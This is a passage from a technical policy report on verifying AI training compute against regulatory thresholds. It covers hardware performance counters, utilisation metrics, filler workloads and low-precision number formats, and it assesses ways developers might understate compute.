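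AMD's counters are closer to what the proposal requires. *MI200 Performance Counters and Metrics* lists separate counters for matrix operations on 8-bit integers and on several floating-point formats, all in units of 512 operations. If the 16-bit counter rises by a million, the chip has performed 512 million 16-bit matrix operations, and this calculation doesn't require the tile size. Because the integer counter is separate, a regulator could leave it out under the EU's rule and include it under California's. However, *System Speed-of-Light*, a page for AMD's profiler, notes that FLOP counters are not available on all of the company's Instinct accelerators.

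Google's cloud monitoring shows TPU customers how heavily they use the matrix hardware, as a percentage. The percentage helps customers find idle chips, but like Nvidia's, it is not a count of total operations.

### Where the errors come from

When there are too few registers to count all the events a user has requested at once, DCGM measures the events in turns and statistically estimates what it missed. On Nvidia's T4, for example, it can measure matrix activity together with 32-bit arithmetic on the general-purpose units, but it has to alternate between matrix activity and 16-bit arithmetic on those units.

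Suppose each training step takes two seconds, one for multiplying matrices and one for exchanging results with other chips. If the software measures matrix work every other second and doubles the result, it could measure all of the multiplication or none of it, giving an estimate of either twice the true figure or zero. In practice the timing would drift and the errors would mostly cancel out over 65 days, unless the developer deliberately kept the work in step with the measurements. A meter with a permanent register for each type of event would avoid the problem, and since it would need to count only a few types of event, this seems to require little extra hardware.

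Taking turns can also produce impossible values, such as a ratio above 100% when its two numbers come from different runs of a kernel. NVIDIA deliberately leaves these values in its reports to keep the other figures consistent.

Counts can also be wrong because of the stage at which the chip counts an instruction. AMD's *MI300 and MI200 series performance counters and metrics* defines its instruction counters by the number of instructions issued, meaning sent for execution. An issued instruction does not always complete at the first attempt. On Nvidia's chips, an instruction may need a constant that is missing from a small cache. The chip then issues the instruction without dispatching it, and issues it again when the constant arrives. A counter at the issue stage would count the same instruction twice.

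Intel's Sandy Bridge processors, released in 2011, had a well-known problem of this kind. They counted a floating-point instruction each time they issued it, and they issued it again if its data had not yet arrived from memory. Programs that spent a lot of time waiting for memory therefore appeared to do far more arithmetic than they did. Intel left these counters out of the Haswell generation in 2013, and the following generation, Broadwell, counted floating-point instructions only once they had completed. The problem was not specific to AI, but it shows that a counter can work as designed and still give the wrong number of operations.

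A counter on the matrix units also misses arithmetic on the chip's general-purpose units, such as normalising values between layers and updating the parameters. In AMD's profiler, the FLOP figure for the general-purpose units excludes matrix instructions, so a full total requires adding the matrix figure. Nvidia's data-centre figure for 32-bit floating-point activity also includes integer work on the same hardware, and a regulator could not separate the two.

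For an ordinary large language model, the missing work is tiny. In a layer with a width of 16,384, as in the 400-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, the matrices require about 6.4 × 10^9 operations per token in the forward pass. If the general-purpose units performed 100 further operations on each of the 16,384 values, they would add 1.6 × 10^6, or less than 0.03%. A developer could hide matrix multiplication by moving it to these units, but on an H100 they reach at most about a seventh of the matrix units' peak speed for 16-bit numbers. Even this slower work could matter near a threshold, so a meter meant to catch deliberate evasion should count operations on both kinds of unit.

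Even for matrix operations alone, one counter may not be enough. NVIDIA documents two separate pipelines for matrix instructions, "Tensor" and "TC" (for Tensor Core), which execute different instructions. A counter attached to only one pipeline would miss the operations in the other. Any scheme covering several generations of chips would need an up-to-date list of the relevant counters for each generation.

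### Measured accuracy

Wassermann and colleagues compared the newer Nvidia interface with Nsight Compute on a chemistry program, Nvidia's version of the LINPACK benchmark and a set of scientific benchmarks. The interface's raw figure for multiprocessor use differed from Nsight Compute's by 28 percentage points on average. The figure for occupancy, which measures how many warps each multiprocessor holds, differed by 9 points.

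Most of this difference came from clock speed and idle time, not from faulty counting. The interface averages over clock cycles, and the clock slows down when the chip is idle, so an idle second contains fewer cycles than a busy one. Nsight Compute measures only while a kernel is running. After the team corrected for clock speed and idle time, the average differences fell to 2.3 points and 1 point.

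This is encouraging for monitoring, but it does not establish how accurate an operation count would be. None of the measured quantities was an operation count. The reference was another Nvidia tool that also relies on the chip's counters, so an error common to both tools would not have shown up.

An operation counter would be easier to check, because the correct count for a simple task can be calculated in advance. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices by the ordinary method takes 2 × 8,192³ operations, or about 1.1 × 10^12. With the HMMA.16816 instruction, the chip should execute exactly 268,435,456 matrix instructions. A different count would mean that the counter was wrong or that the software had used another method. A laboratory could repeat the test for every number format and many matrix sizes. These tests would show whether the counter works when no one is trying to deceive it, but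 not whether someone could.

### Counting from the shapes of tensors

Software can also count operations without consulting the chip. PyTorch, the most widely used programming framework for AI, includes a tool called FlopCounterMode. The numbers in a neural network are stored in arrays called tensors, and PyTorch knows the dimensions of each one. The tool intercepts each operation as the program runs and looks up a formula for it. When the program multiplies an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix, the tool adds

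2 × m × k × n

to the total. It never measures how the chip does the work. An operation for which it has no formula adds nothing, so it leaves out the small tasks on the general-purpose units, and it can also miss matrix products in custom code unless the developer supplies a formula.

This is a nominal count, like LINPACK's, and over one forward and one backward pass it gives model FLOP. The chip's count is usually higher, because matrix units work on whole tiles and software fills any gap at the edge with zeros. For two 100 × 100 matrices, the formula gives 2 million operations. With 16 × 8 × 16 tiles, the dimensions round up to 112, 104 and 112, so the chip performs 2.6 million, or 30% more. Padding adds far less for large models, because developers normally choose dimensions that divide evenly into tiles. The chip can also perform fewer operations than the shapes imply. For instance,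 a language model does not compare a token with later tokens, and well-written attention code skips most of those comparisons, but a formula based only on the shapes would include them.

FlopCounterMode also counts the matrix products repeated during recomputation. To obtain model FLOP, the developer has to count a step with recomputation switched off or subtract the repeated part. This is fairly easy because the tool, unlike the chip, can identify which part of the program called each operation.

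FlopCounterMode therefore suits the Commission's definition better than any counter on the chip, and it is much easier to use. But it runs inside the developer's own program, so the developer could run it on a smaller model than the one it trained, or change a counting formula, and the output would look just as plausible.

### Who controls the counters

The chip's count is harder to falsify than a figure in the developer's program, but whoever runs the machine still controls current counters. A user with the right permissions chooses which events to count, when to start and stop, and when to reset the registers. NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference* explains that, for security reasons, only administrators have access by default. This protects users of a shared machine from one another, but it doesn't help a regulator, because the administrator works for the developer or its cloud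 provider.

An administrator can also stop the readings without interrupting the training. DCGM and Nvidia's developer tools need the same hardware, so Nvidia recommends pausing DCGM's collection while another tool is in use. During the pause, DCGM returns blank values. These values alone don't show whether an engineer was debugging or someone was concealing work.

Operators can already send readings to an outsider. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* describes a software agent that collects DCGM measurements and machine details from computers enrolled in the company's Fleet Intelligence service. But the agent runs on those same computers, under the operator's control. Ansari considered adapting existing counters the cheapest route to on-chip metering, but also the weakest against a dishonest operator, because the counters are accessible through firmware interfaces and were designed for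 debugging. He thought they could be useful in domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate.

Confidential computing may not solve this problem, because detailed readings of a chip's activity can reveal something about the data or the program. In this mode, the processor and the accelerator protect a customer's data even from the people who run the machine, and attestation lets the customer check the hardware first. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) discusses performance counters among the threats to confidential computing, along with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing.

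Nvidia's tools reflect this concern. According to Nvidia's *Known Issues* page for Nsight Compute, the tool cannot profile a GPU in any confidential-computing mode. Other ways of reading the counters may not have this limit. For developers who need profiling, Nvidia created a "DevTools" mode, which imitates confidential computing with the protections turned off. According to Nvidia's release notes for its Hopper chips, a GPU started in this mode fails attestation, as it should, because its data is no longer protected.

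On those chips, a developer can have either Nsight Compute's detailed counts or a valid attestation, but not both at once. This conflict is probably avoidable, because a profiler reveals what happened in each kernel, while checking a run against a threshold requires only its total operation count, which would reveal much less. Nvidia could keep blocking access to the detailed counters in confidential mode and still let the chip sign that total, but it would have to build this as a separate function.

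## Active cycles, utilisation and idle time

Instead of counting operations, a chip could sign a simpler figure: its hours of use, its active cycles or its utilisation. The regulator would then have to convert the figure into operations, and the result can be far too high.

### Hours, active cycles and percentages

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they were powered on or allocated to a job. Allocated hours are easy to obtain, because cloud providers need them for billing. Erben and colleagues noted that compute providers could help verify estimates based on hardware, whereas estimates based on a model's architecture require details that developers may want to keep secret.

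Powered hours and allocated hours can differ. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection allocated 64 of the 72 chips in each rack to its main job and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less urgent work. Powered hours for those racks would be an eighth higher than allocated hours. Neither figure shows what the chips did, because a chip that sits idle all night after another chip has failed accumulates as many hours as one that trains all night.

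A count of active cycles excludes idle time because it rises only when the matrix unit is working. It does not show how many operations the unit performed in each cycle, so the regulator has to assume a number. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, an Nvidia paper (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), reports that each of an H100's 132 multiprocessors can perform 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers per cycle, or about 541,000 per cycle for the whole chip. If the chips in the hypothetical run had the same capacity per cycle, each would record about 5.5 × 10^15 active cycles. The capacity per cycle changes with the number format.

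A utilisation of 53% could describe one second or two months. To convert it into a number of operations, the regulator needs to know the length of the period, the chip's peak speed, its actual clock speed during that period, and which part of the chip the percentage describes.

### Why 100% utilisation can mean little arithmetic

In Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, "GPU utilisation" is the share of time in which at least one kernel was running. The reading can therefore be 100% even if the kernel occupies only one of 132 multiprocessors or only copies data.

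Suppose one of the hypothetical chips generates text for a single user, and its memory delivers 3 × 10^12 bytes per second. For each token, the chip must read every parameter it holds. A 16-bit parameter takes two bytes and is used in two operations, so the chip performs 3 × 10^12 operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak. A kernel is running the whole time, so GPU utilisation is 100% even though the matrix unit does almost nothing.

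Training is less extreme because the chip uses each parameter for many tokens at once. Even so, *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that GPU utilisation can stay high while a chip waits for its memory and its useful output drops. Waiting for the network can have the same effect, because the software that exchanges results between chips also runs as kernels. A regulator would therefore learn little more from a signed record of GPU utilisation than from the chip-hours.

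### Model FLOP and hardware FLOP utilisation

Two other percentages, model FLOP utilisation (MFU) and hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU), compare the run's arithmetic rate with the chips' peak rate. MFU counts only the model FLOP, while HFU counts all the FLOP the chips execute. For the hypothetical run, MFU is 40% and HFU is 53%, as calculated earlier.

A chip could sign an approximation of HFU, but it could not measure MFU by itself. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* points out that a simulator can calculate MFU without any physical hardware.

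Pedersen and colleagues approximated HFU from two readings that Nvidia's chips already provide. They multiplied the share of cycles in which the matrix unit was active by the ratio of the current clock speed to the maximum. In 3,500 tests on single matrix multiplications, the average error was between 0.6 and 3.5 percentage points, depending on the chip and number format. The estimates were mostly too high because of padding.

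Across 608 real training jobs, this measure and the MFU reported by software had almost identical averages, 25.0% and 25.1%, but they differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points on individual jobs. That is about a quarter of the typical value, which is too much to decide a case close to a threshold. On a very large run, the average difference was less than one percentage point over 711 hours on 6,144 chips.

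Some of the largest differences came from errors in the software's figures. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported an MFU of 54%, while the counters gave 26%. The software had used the wrong formula for the model's architecture, which overstated the operations about threefold. The corrected MFU was 18%. For another job, the software reported 26% and the counters gave 34%, mainly because the software had ignored recomputation. These developers had no apparent reason to mislead anyone, so hardware readings would be useful to a regulator even if every developer were honest.

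Recent published MFU values are often low. Reflection reported 21% for Beam's initial training during steady running, 18% including the slow periods after restarts, and 7.7% for a later stage with passages of up to 512,000 tokens. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% over 235,000 hours on Nvidia A100s, with a peak of 31%, and well below 10% for the final stages of training. Pedersen and colleagues found an average of about 20% over two weeks on a group of Nvidia's own clusters, although they described 35–50% as healthy.

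Some earlier runs achieved higher utilisation than Beam. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), and Google reported 46% for PaLM in 2022, with an HFU of 58%. Both were dense models, whereas Beam is a mixture-of-experts model. It does less arithmetic per stored parameter and has to send tokens between chips, which probably explains part of the difference.

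Published utilisation values are comparable only if they divide by the same kind of peak speed. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the speed of training with 4-bit numbers by the chip's peak for 16-bit numbers, and notes that the result can exceed 100%.

### Chip-hours as an upper limit

At an MFU of 40%, each hypothetical chip performs 4 × 10^14 model FLOP per second. The run therefore takes

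(3.6 × 10^25) ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 9 × 10^10 chip-seconds

This is 25 million chip-hours, or about 65 days on 16,000 chips. Multiplying the chip-seconds by the peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s gives 9 × 10^25 operations, 2.5 times the model FLOP.

Multiplying chip-hours by peak speed gives the most operations the chips can have executed, however good the software was, so the regulator doesn't have to believe anyone's utilisation figure. At peak speed, these chips would need about 2.8 million chip-hours to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and 28 million to reach California's threshold of 10^26. A developer that used only 2 million chip-hours in total is certainly below the EU threshold, and the hypothetical run, at 25 million, is certainly below California's. This test is cheap and could clear many small developers without new hardware, provided that the list of chips is complete and the peak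 is right for the number format.

The upper limit is a poor estimate of the compute used. If the hypothetical run had an MFU of 35% instead of 40%, it would take 74 days and the upper limit would rise to 1.03 × 10^26 operations. The developer would have trained the same model on the same data, but a regulator that treated the limit as a count would now place the run above California's threshold.

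Beam's initial training shows how large the error can be. It used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, and Reflection gives the peak of each chip as 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Running at peak throughout would give an upper limit of 2.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold and almost eight times the 3.3 × 10^24 model FLOP calculated earlier for this stage.

A regulator could narrow the estimate by assuming a typical utilisation. Erben and colleagues put MFU for language models between 20% and 60%. For the hypothetical run, this gives 1.8 × 10^25 to 5.4 × 10^25 operations. That range is above the EU threshold and below California's, so the chip-hours are enough to determine whether the run crossed either one. For Beam's initial training, the range is 5 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25, which includes the EU threshold. The true figure is below this range because Beam's utilisation was low even during training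 and the hours include interruptions.

If the regulator instead accepts the developer's own utilisation figure, the developer can understate it. Suppose a run has an upper limit of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a real MFU of 45%, or 1.1 × 10^25 model FLOP. If the developer claimed an MFU of 35%, which is plausible, the total would fall to 8.8 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating the best utilisation a given workload could achieve on a given cluster as an open research problem. Even with such an estimate, the regulator wouldn't know the run's real utilisation, because real runs often fall well short of the best achievable.

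### Where the time goes

Chips spend much of their idle time waiting for other chips. In a typical large run, the chips calculate their adjustments to the parameters, exchange them, and start the next step together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates the communication overhead at about 10–15% on 64 chips. Developers may also divide the model's layers among groups of chips. The last group then has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and the first group can run out of work before the others finish. The guide estimates that this adds 15–25% idle time with four groups.

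Time that a chip spends waiting for memory or the network adds to chip-hours, and GPU utilisation can stay at 100% during the wait. Waiting correctly lowers the percentage of time the matrix unit is active, and it doesn't add to the total active cycles or operations.

Faulty software can waste far more time. Pedersen and colleagues describe a run on 256 H100s in which someone had left a debugging option on. The option made the chips exchange extra messages through ordinary processors, and the matrix units were idle for most of each step. Measured utilisation rose 2.5-fold when the team removed the option. Until then, the run was presumably using about 2.5 times as many chip-hours as the same arithmetic needed.

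Failures also add chip-hours. During Beam's initial training, the job had to recover 103 times. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new training step, and the chips took 34 minutes to return to 90% of their normal speed. Reflection also used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days. Only 77% of the run's time went into training steps that it kept.

At the median length, 103 recoveries would take about 17 hours. That leaves at least two days for longer interruptions and for training that Reflection lost when it returned to an earlier saved version. The chips executed the lost steps, so they add to the active cycles, the operation count and the hours, but contribute nothing to the finished model. For Beam, the effect might be larger than the 1% loss of efficiency estimated for Llama 3.

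Changes in clock speed mainly distort measurements given as percentages. A chip's peak rate of operations assumes its highest clock speed, but chips slow down to stay within their power and temperature limits. When Pedersen and colleagues had an H100 multiply large matrices continuously, its clock varied between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz, averaging 1,352 MHz, compared with a maximum of 1,830 MHz for its matrix units. Multiplying the percentage of active cycles by the peak rate would therefore overstate the number of operations by 35%.

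A running total of active cycles avoids this error, because a slower clock produces fewer cycles and the chip can do the same amount of work in each. If a chip signs a percentage, it should sign the clock speed too. The clock speed doesn't need to be read often, because sampling it every 30 seconds in a 50-minute test on a newer chip added less than a quarter of a percentage point of error.

Operators sometimes slow their chips deliberately. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of about 83,000 chips with a fixed supply of electricity. Meta first limited each chip to 960 watts instead of the maximum 1,200, and later raised the limit to 1,020. It projected that a limit of 1,000 watts would reduce each chip's performance by only 5%, and the power saved could run additional chips. On such a cluster,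 multiplying hours by the advertised peak speed overstates the number of operations even when no chip is waiting.

### Filler operations

Idle chips also cause a problem for the electricity supply. When tens of thousands of chips pause together to exchange results, a data centre's power use can drop by tens of megawatts and rise again within seconds. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, warns that these swings could damage generators or destabilise the grid if they occur at certain frequencies. One remedy is to have the chips do pointless arithmetic during the pauses.

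Their program, Firefly, starts multiplying matrices when a chip's activity falls and stops when training needs the chip again. It slows training by less than 5%. Meta's version continuously sends instructions to the matrix units, using numbers generated on the chip, and backs off when those instructions take longer than expected. According to Ardestani and colleagues, it can draw nearly 800 watts per chip and slows training by less than 3%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar system that fills gaps in activity with small matrix multiplications.

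A counter on the matrix unit would record all of this work. The work does not improve the model, so under the European Commission's general rule it should not count towards the threshold. In the hypothetical run, the chips leave 4.2 × 10^25 operations of their theoretical capacity unused. If filler took up half of that, the operation count would rise from 4.8 × 10^25 to 6.9 × 10^25. The real addition could be much smaller, because operators run filler to draw a certain amount of power and have no reason to maximise operations. Filler always moves the count towards the upper limit calculated from chip-hours. It also raises active cycles and utilisation but hardly changes the chip-hours.

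Separating filler from training is difficult with current counters. Choukse and colleagues note that the chips have no activity counters for individual programs, so Firefly has to stop periodically to check whether training has resumed. Oracle also found it hard to tell from standard readings whether training or filler was keeping a chip busy. A dishonest developer could therefore run a second training job and describe its operations as filler.

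A second counter, for memory traffic, might help. Training has to read parameters and data from the chip's main memory, which Meta's filler does not use. If a chip signed its memory traffic along with its operation count, a large amount of arithmetic with almost no traffic would be consistent with this kind of filler. The evidence would be weaker for other kinds, and a developer could write filler that does use memory.

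Operators can also smooth the power supply without extra arithmetic. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with capacitors that store 65 joules per chip, enough to offset a 1,000-watt change for 65 milliseconds. When a job stops, a separate "power burner" keeps drawing power, then gradually draws less. If the burner does not use the matrix units, a matrix counter would not record its work. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a power supply for each rack that spreads sudden changes over 30 seconds or more.

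If operators widely adopted such equipment, they would need less filler. However, Oracle says that the smoothing features built into some newer Nvidia racks last only one or two years, depending on use, and that it could quickly install its software on machines it already had. A meter designed now would probably have to allow for filler.

### Comparing the readings

The table compares the readings as estimates of the operations that chips execute in training, including recomputation.

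| Reading | What it measures | Main bias | What the regulator must know to convert it to FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Time powered on or allocated | Far too high if multiplied by peak speed, because it includes all idle time | Peak speed and average hardware FLOP utilisation |
| Active cycles of the matrix unit | Cycles in which the unit is working | Too high if the unit works below capacity or runs filler | Operations per active cycle in each number format |
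| Utilisation percentage | Share of time or cycles in which a chosen part of the chip is busy | Far too high for "GPU utilisation"; for the matrix unit, too high if the clock runs below its maximum or the unit runs filler | Which part it describes, the length of the period, clock speed and peak speed |
| Operation count | Operations the chip executes | Too high if it includes padding or filler | Nothing for the raw total; the amount of filler and padding for training alone |

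## Number formats and sparsity

The same chip can multiply 4-bit, 8-bit, 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, and it completes more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. A law that sets its threshold in operations has to count all these operations equally or give them different weights. Multiplications by zero raise a similar problem, because chips can skip some of them but perform many others as usual.

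### The formats and their speeds

A floating-point number has one bit for the sign, several for the exponent, which sets the number's size, and the rest for its significant digits. The 32-bit format has 8 exponent bits and 23 digit bits. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, keeps the 8 exponent bits but has only 7 digit bits, so it covers the same range less precisely. A common 8-bit format has 4 exponent bits and 3 digit bits. The 4-bit format has 2 exponent bits and 1 digit bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives.

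Because 4-bit numbers can take so few values, they need a scaling factor, which a block of numbers shares. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.03. Dividing it by a scaling factor of 0.005 gives 6, the largest 4-bit value. Another number in the block, 0.012, becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2, so the chip later treats it as 0.010. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, compares two such formats. In MXFP4, 32 numbers share a factor, which must be a power of two. In Nvidia's NVFP4, only 16 numbers share a factor, and the factor is an 8-bit floating-point number, so the scaling is more precise.

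Halving the number of bits per number roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, because the same memory and wiring can deliver twice as many numbers per clock cycle. It also shrinks each multiplier by more than half, because the circuit has a structure similar to long multiplication, which multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Designers can use the space for more multipliers, but they choose how many to build for each format. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) lists the peak speeds of three recent Nvidia chips, shown in the table in units of 10^15 operations per second.

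| Format | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit floating-point | 9 | 14 | 35 |
| 8-bit floating-point | 4.5 | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| 8-bit integer | 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 16-bit floating-point | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 32-bit floating-point | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| 64-bit floating-point | 0.037 | 0.0012 | 0.033 |

The B200's speed exactly doubles each time the bit width halves, from 16 bits down to 4. But the B300 is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, and Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

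The gain in real training can be much smaller. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that training a small language model mostly in 4 bits was about 20% faster than training it in 16 bits. If the 4-bit matrix products ran four times as fast as before, they must have taken up only about 22% of the original training time. Larger models spend more of their time multiplying matrices, so they would probably gain more.

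### How well low-precision training works

By 2025, 8-bit training was common enough for Nvidia to use it as the baseline when it tested 4-bit training. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes how the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in each format. The 4-bit model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, was less than 1% above the 8-bit model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% above it at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did somewhat worse at coding, with 57.4% against 59.9% on one test, though Nvidia suspected that this difference was noise.

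Only part of the arithmetic in this run used 4 bits. Linear layers multiply their inputs by matrices of parameters, and Nvidia kept 16% of these layers in BF16 because training failed when all of them used 4 bits. The attention step, the normalisation layers and the output layer also stayed at 16 or 32 bits. The main copy of the parameters stayed at 32 bits, since a shorter format could round away the tiny adjustments that each training step makes. Even in a 4-bit matrix product, the chip multiplies 4-bit numbers but adds the results at higher precision.

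Nvidia has since used the method on larger runs. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes 4-bit training on up to 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, which Nvidia trained on 20 trillion tokens. To estimate how much 4-bit training raised the loss, the team copied the unfinished model at three points and trained each copy in 16 bits for another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the copies. This test takes much less compute than repeating the whole run in 16 bits, but it could miss lasting damage from the earlier 4-bit training.

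Short tests can miss failures in 4-bit training. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with every linear layer in 4 bits, and training broke down only after 300 billion tokens. When they kept the last 15% of the network in 16 bits, the model reached a trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2% above that of 16-bit training. For a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the gap was less than 0.81%. *Dory1.0-4B* made no exception for the first or last layers and trained in 4 bits for 4.5 trillion tokens before switching to 16, so the need for exceptions may depend on the model's design.

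Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips that make 4-bit training worthwhile. However, Nvidia has published Nemotron 3 Ultra's parameters and training recipe, so other researchers can at least test the finished model.

### What one operation should count for

A regulator could count 4-bit and 16-bit operations equally, weight each operation by its number of bits, or weight it by its effect on the model's quality.

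US export controls weight operations by bit length. They rate chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), defined as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Here MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step contains two operations. TPP is therefore the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits. For the B200, this gives 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, and the 8-bit and 4-bit speeds give the same result.

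The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs these controls, uses TPP to decide which chips need a licence. One limit in BIS (2023) is a TPP of 4,800, which corresponds to 300 trillion 16-bit or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Under a later rule, BIS (2026), the agency considers exports to China case by case for some chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200.

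TPP rates a chip's speed, but the same weights could apply to the work done in a training run. The threshold would then need converting too. If the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations refers to 16-bit operations, the bit-weighted threshold is 1.6 × 10^26. The table shows the plain and bit-weighted counts for the hypothetical run's 3.6 × 10^25 model FLOP.

| Format of the hypothetical run | Plain count | Bit-weighted count | Bit-weighted count as a multiple of the converted EU threshold |
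|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 3.6 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^26 | 3.6 |
| 8-bit | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 1.8 |
| 4-bit | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 0.9 |
| 4-bit, with 15% of operations in 16-bit | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 1.3 |

In the last row, the 16-bit operations make up 15% of the plain count but 41% of the bit-weighted one. The result also depends on how the law defines bit length. In NVFP4, 16 numbers share an 8-bit scaling factor, which adds half a bit per number. If that half bit counted, the pure 4-bit run would come to 1.62 × 10^26, just above the converted threshold instead of just below it. The law would also have to base bit length on the numbers being multiplied, as the export measure does, and not on the longer numbers in the additions.

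The main argument for bit weighting is that it tracks hardware use. A B200 at peak speed adds the same amount to the bit-weighted total every second whether it works in 16, 8 or 4 bits, so a regulator could convert chip-hours into an upper limit without knowing the format. This conversion no longer works on Rubin, where the weighted peak is 64,000 in 16 bits but 140,000 in 8 or 4 bits.

Hardware use is a poor measure of how good the model is, though. With the same chips and time, a developer could perform up to four times as many operations in 4 bits as in 16, and use them to train a larger model on more text. The model would be considerably better, but the bit-weighted total would stay the same. A developer 3.6 times over the EU threshold could also get under it by changing the number format, which would increase its loss by perhaps 1%.

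Counting all operations equally avoids this problem. Erben and colleagues supported this method because a model trained in 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained in 16 bits with the same number of operations. The 4-bit results suggest that roughly the same is true of shorter formats, as long as the developer keeps the sensitive layers at higher precision. The method also fits the usual formula, 6 × P × D, which doesn't depend on the number format.

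However, a threshold set as a fixed plain count gets cheaper to reach as chips get faster at short formats, so it will catch developers with smaller budgets. Erben and colleagues listed the link between compute and money as an advantage of compute thresholds, because it concentrates regulation on the developers with the most resources. Faster chips weaken that link anyway, and short formats weaken it sooner.

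The plain count is also harder to defend for extremely short formats. BitNet, a type of language model whose parameters are single bits, replaces most multiplications with additions. For such models, Erben and colleagues suggested that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16. They based this figure on a multiplication and an addition together taking about 38 times less energy in BitNet than in a 16-bit model. Weighting operations by energy conflicts with their own advice to count all operations equally. If only the multiplications disappeared, the count would fall by about half. For the hypothetical run, halving the count gives 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold, whereas the factor of 0.16 gives 9.6 × 10^23, which is far below it.

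Weighting by quality comes closest to the purpose of a threshold, which is to identify capable models. Suppose that loss falls in proportion to C^−α as training compute C rises. If training in a short format raises the loss by a fraction g, each operation is worth

w = (1 + g)^(−1/α)

of a full-precision operation. Early research on language models put α at about 0.05. A loss gap of 0.4%, as in Nemotron 3 Ultra, then gives a weight of 0.92, and a gap of 1% gives 0.82. The hypothetical run would count as 3.3 × 10^25 or 3.0 × 10^25 operations. If α were only 0.025, a 1% gap would give a weight of 0.67 and a total of 2.4 × 10^25. Even this is much closer to the plain count than to bit weighting, which gives a 4-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one.

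In practice, nobody could calculate these weights reliably. The loss gap depends on the model, the length of the run and the training recipe, and measuring it properly requires a second run in a longer format. The legal weight of a 4-bit operation would change as research improved the recipes. The recipe that Agrusa and colleagues proposed narrowed the gap by 0.24 percentage points on one model and 0.36 on the other. Loss is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do.

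Current law favours counting all operations equally, whatever their number format. The European Commission's guidelines say that developers should do so "independently of floating-point precision". California's SB 53 doesn't mention weighting operations, so on a literal reading each one counts once. The format still matters for the Commission's hardware-based method, which must use the chip's peak speed for the format used in training. A developer that trained in 8 bits on B200s but used the 16-bit peak speed would report half the correct figure.

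### Integers and emulated precision

Developers can also train with integers. Agrusa and colleagues mention two methods, SwitchBack and JetFire, that train transformers, the usual type of language model, with 8-bit integers. The AI Act names only floating-point operations, so on a literal reading integer operations would not count towards the 10^25 threshold, although they do the same work in the model. A court might reject that reading because it would defeat the purpose of the threshold, but the Commission's guidelines do not settle the point.

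The loophole would be slow to use on Nvidia's newest chips. At 8 bits, the B300 is 30 times slower with integers than with floating-point numbers, and Rubin is 70 times slower. On the B200 and AMD's MI355X, however, the two speeds are about equal, and Google's published figures for its TPU v6e list integer speed as twice the floating-point speed, according to Uchino and colleagues. A meter should therefore record integer matrix operations even where they do not yet clearly count under the law.

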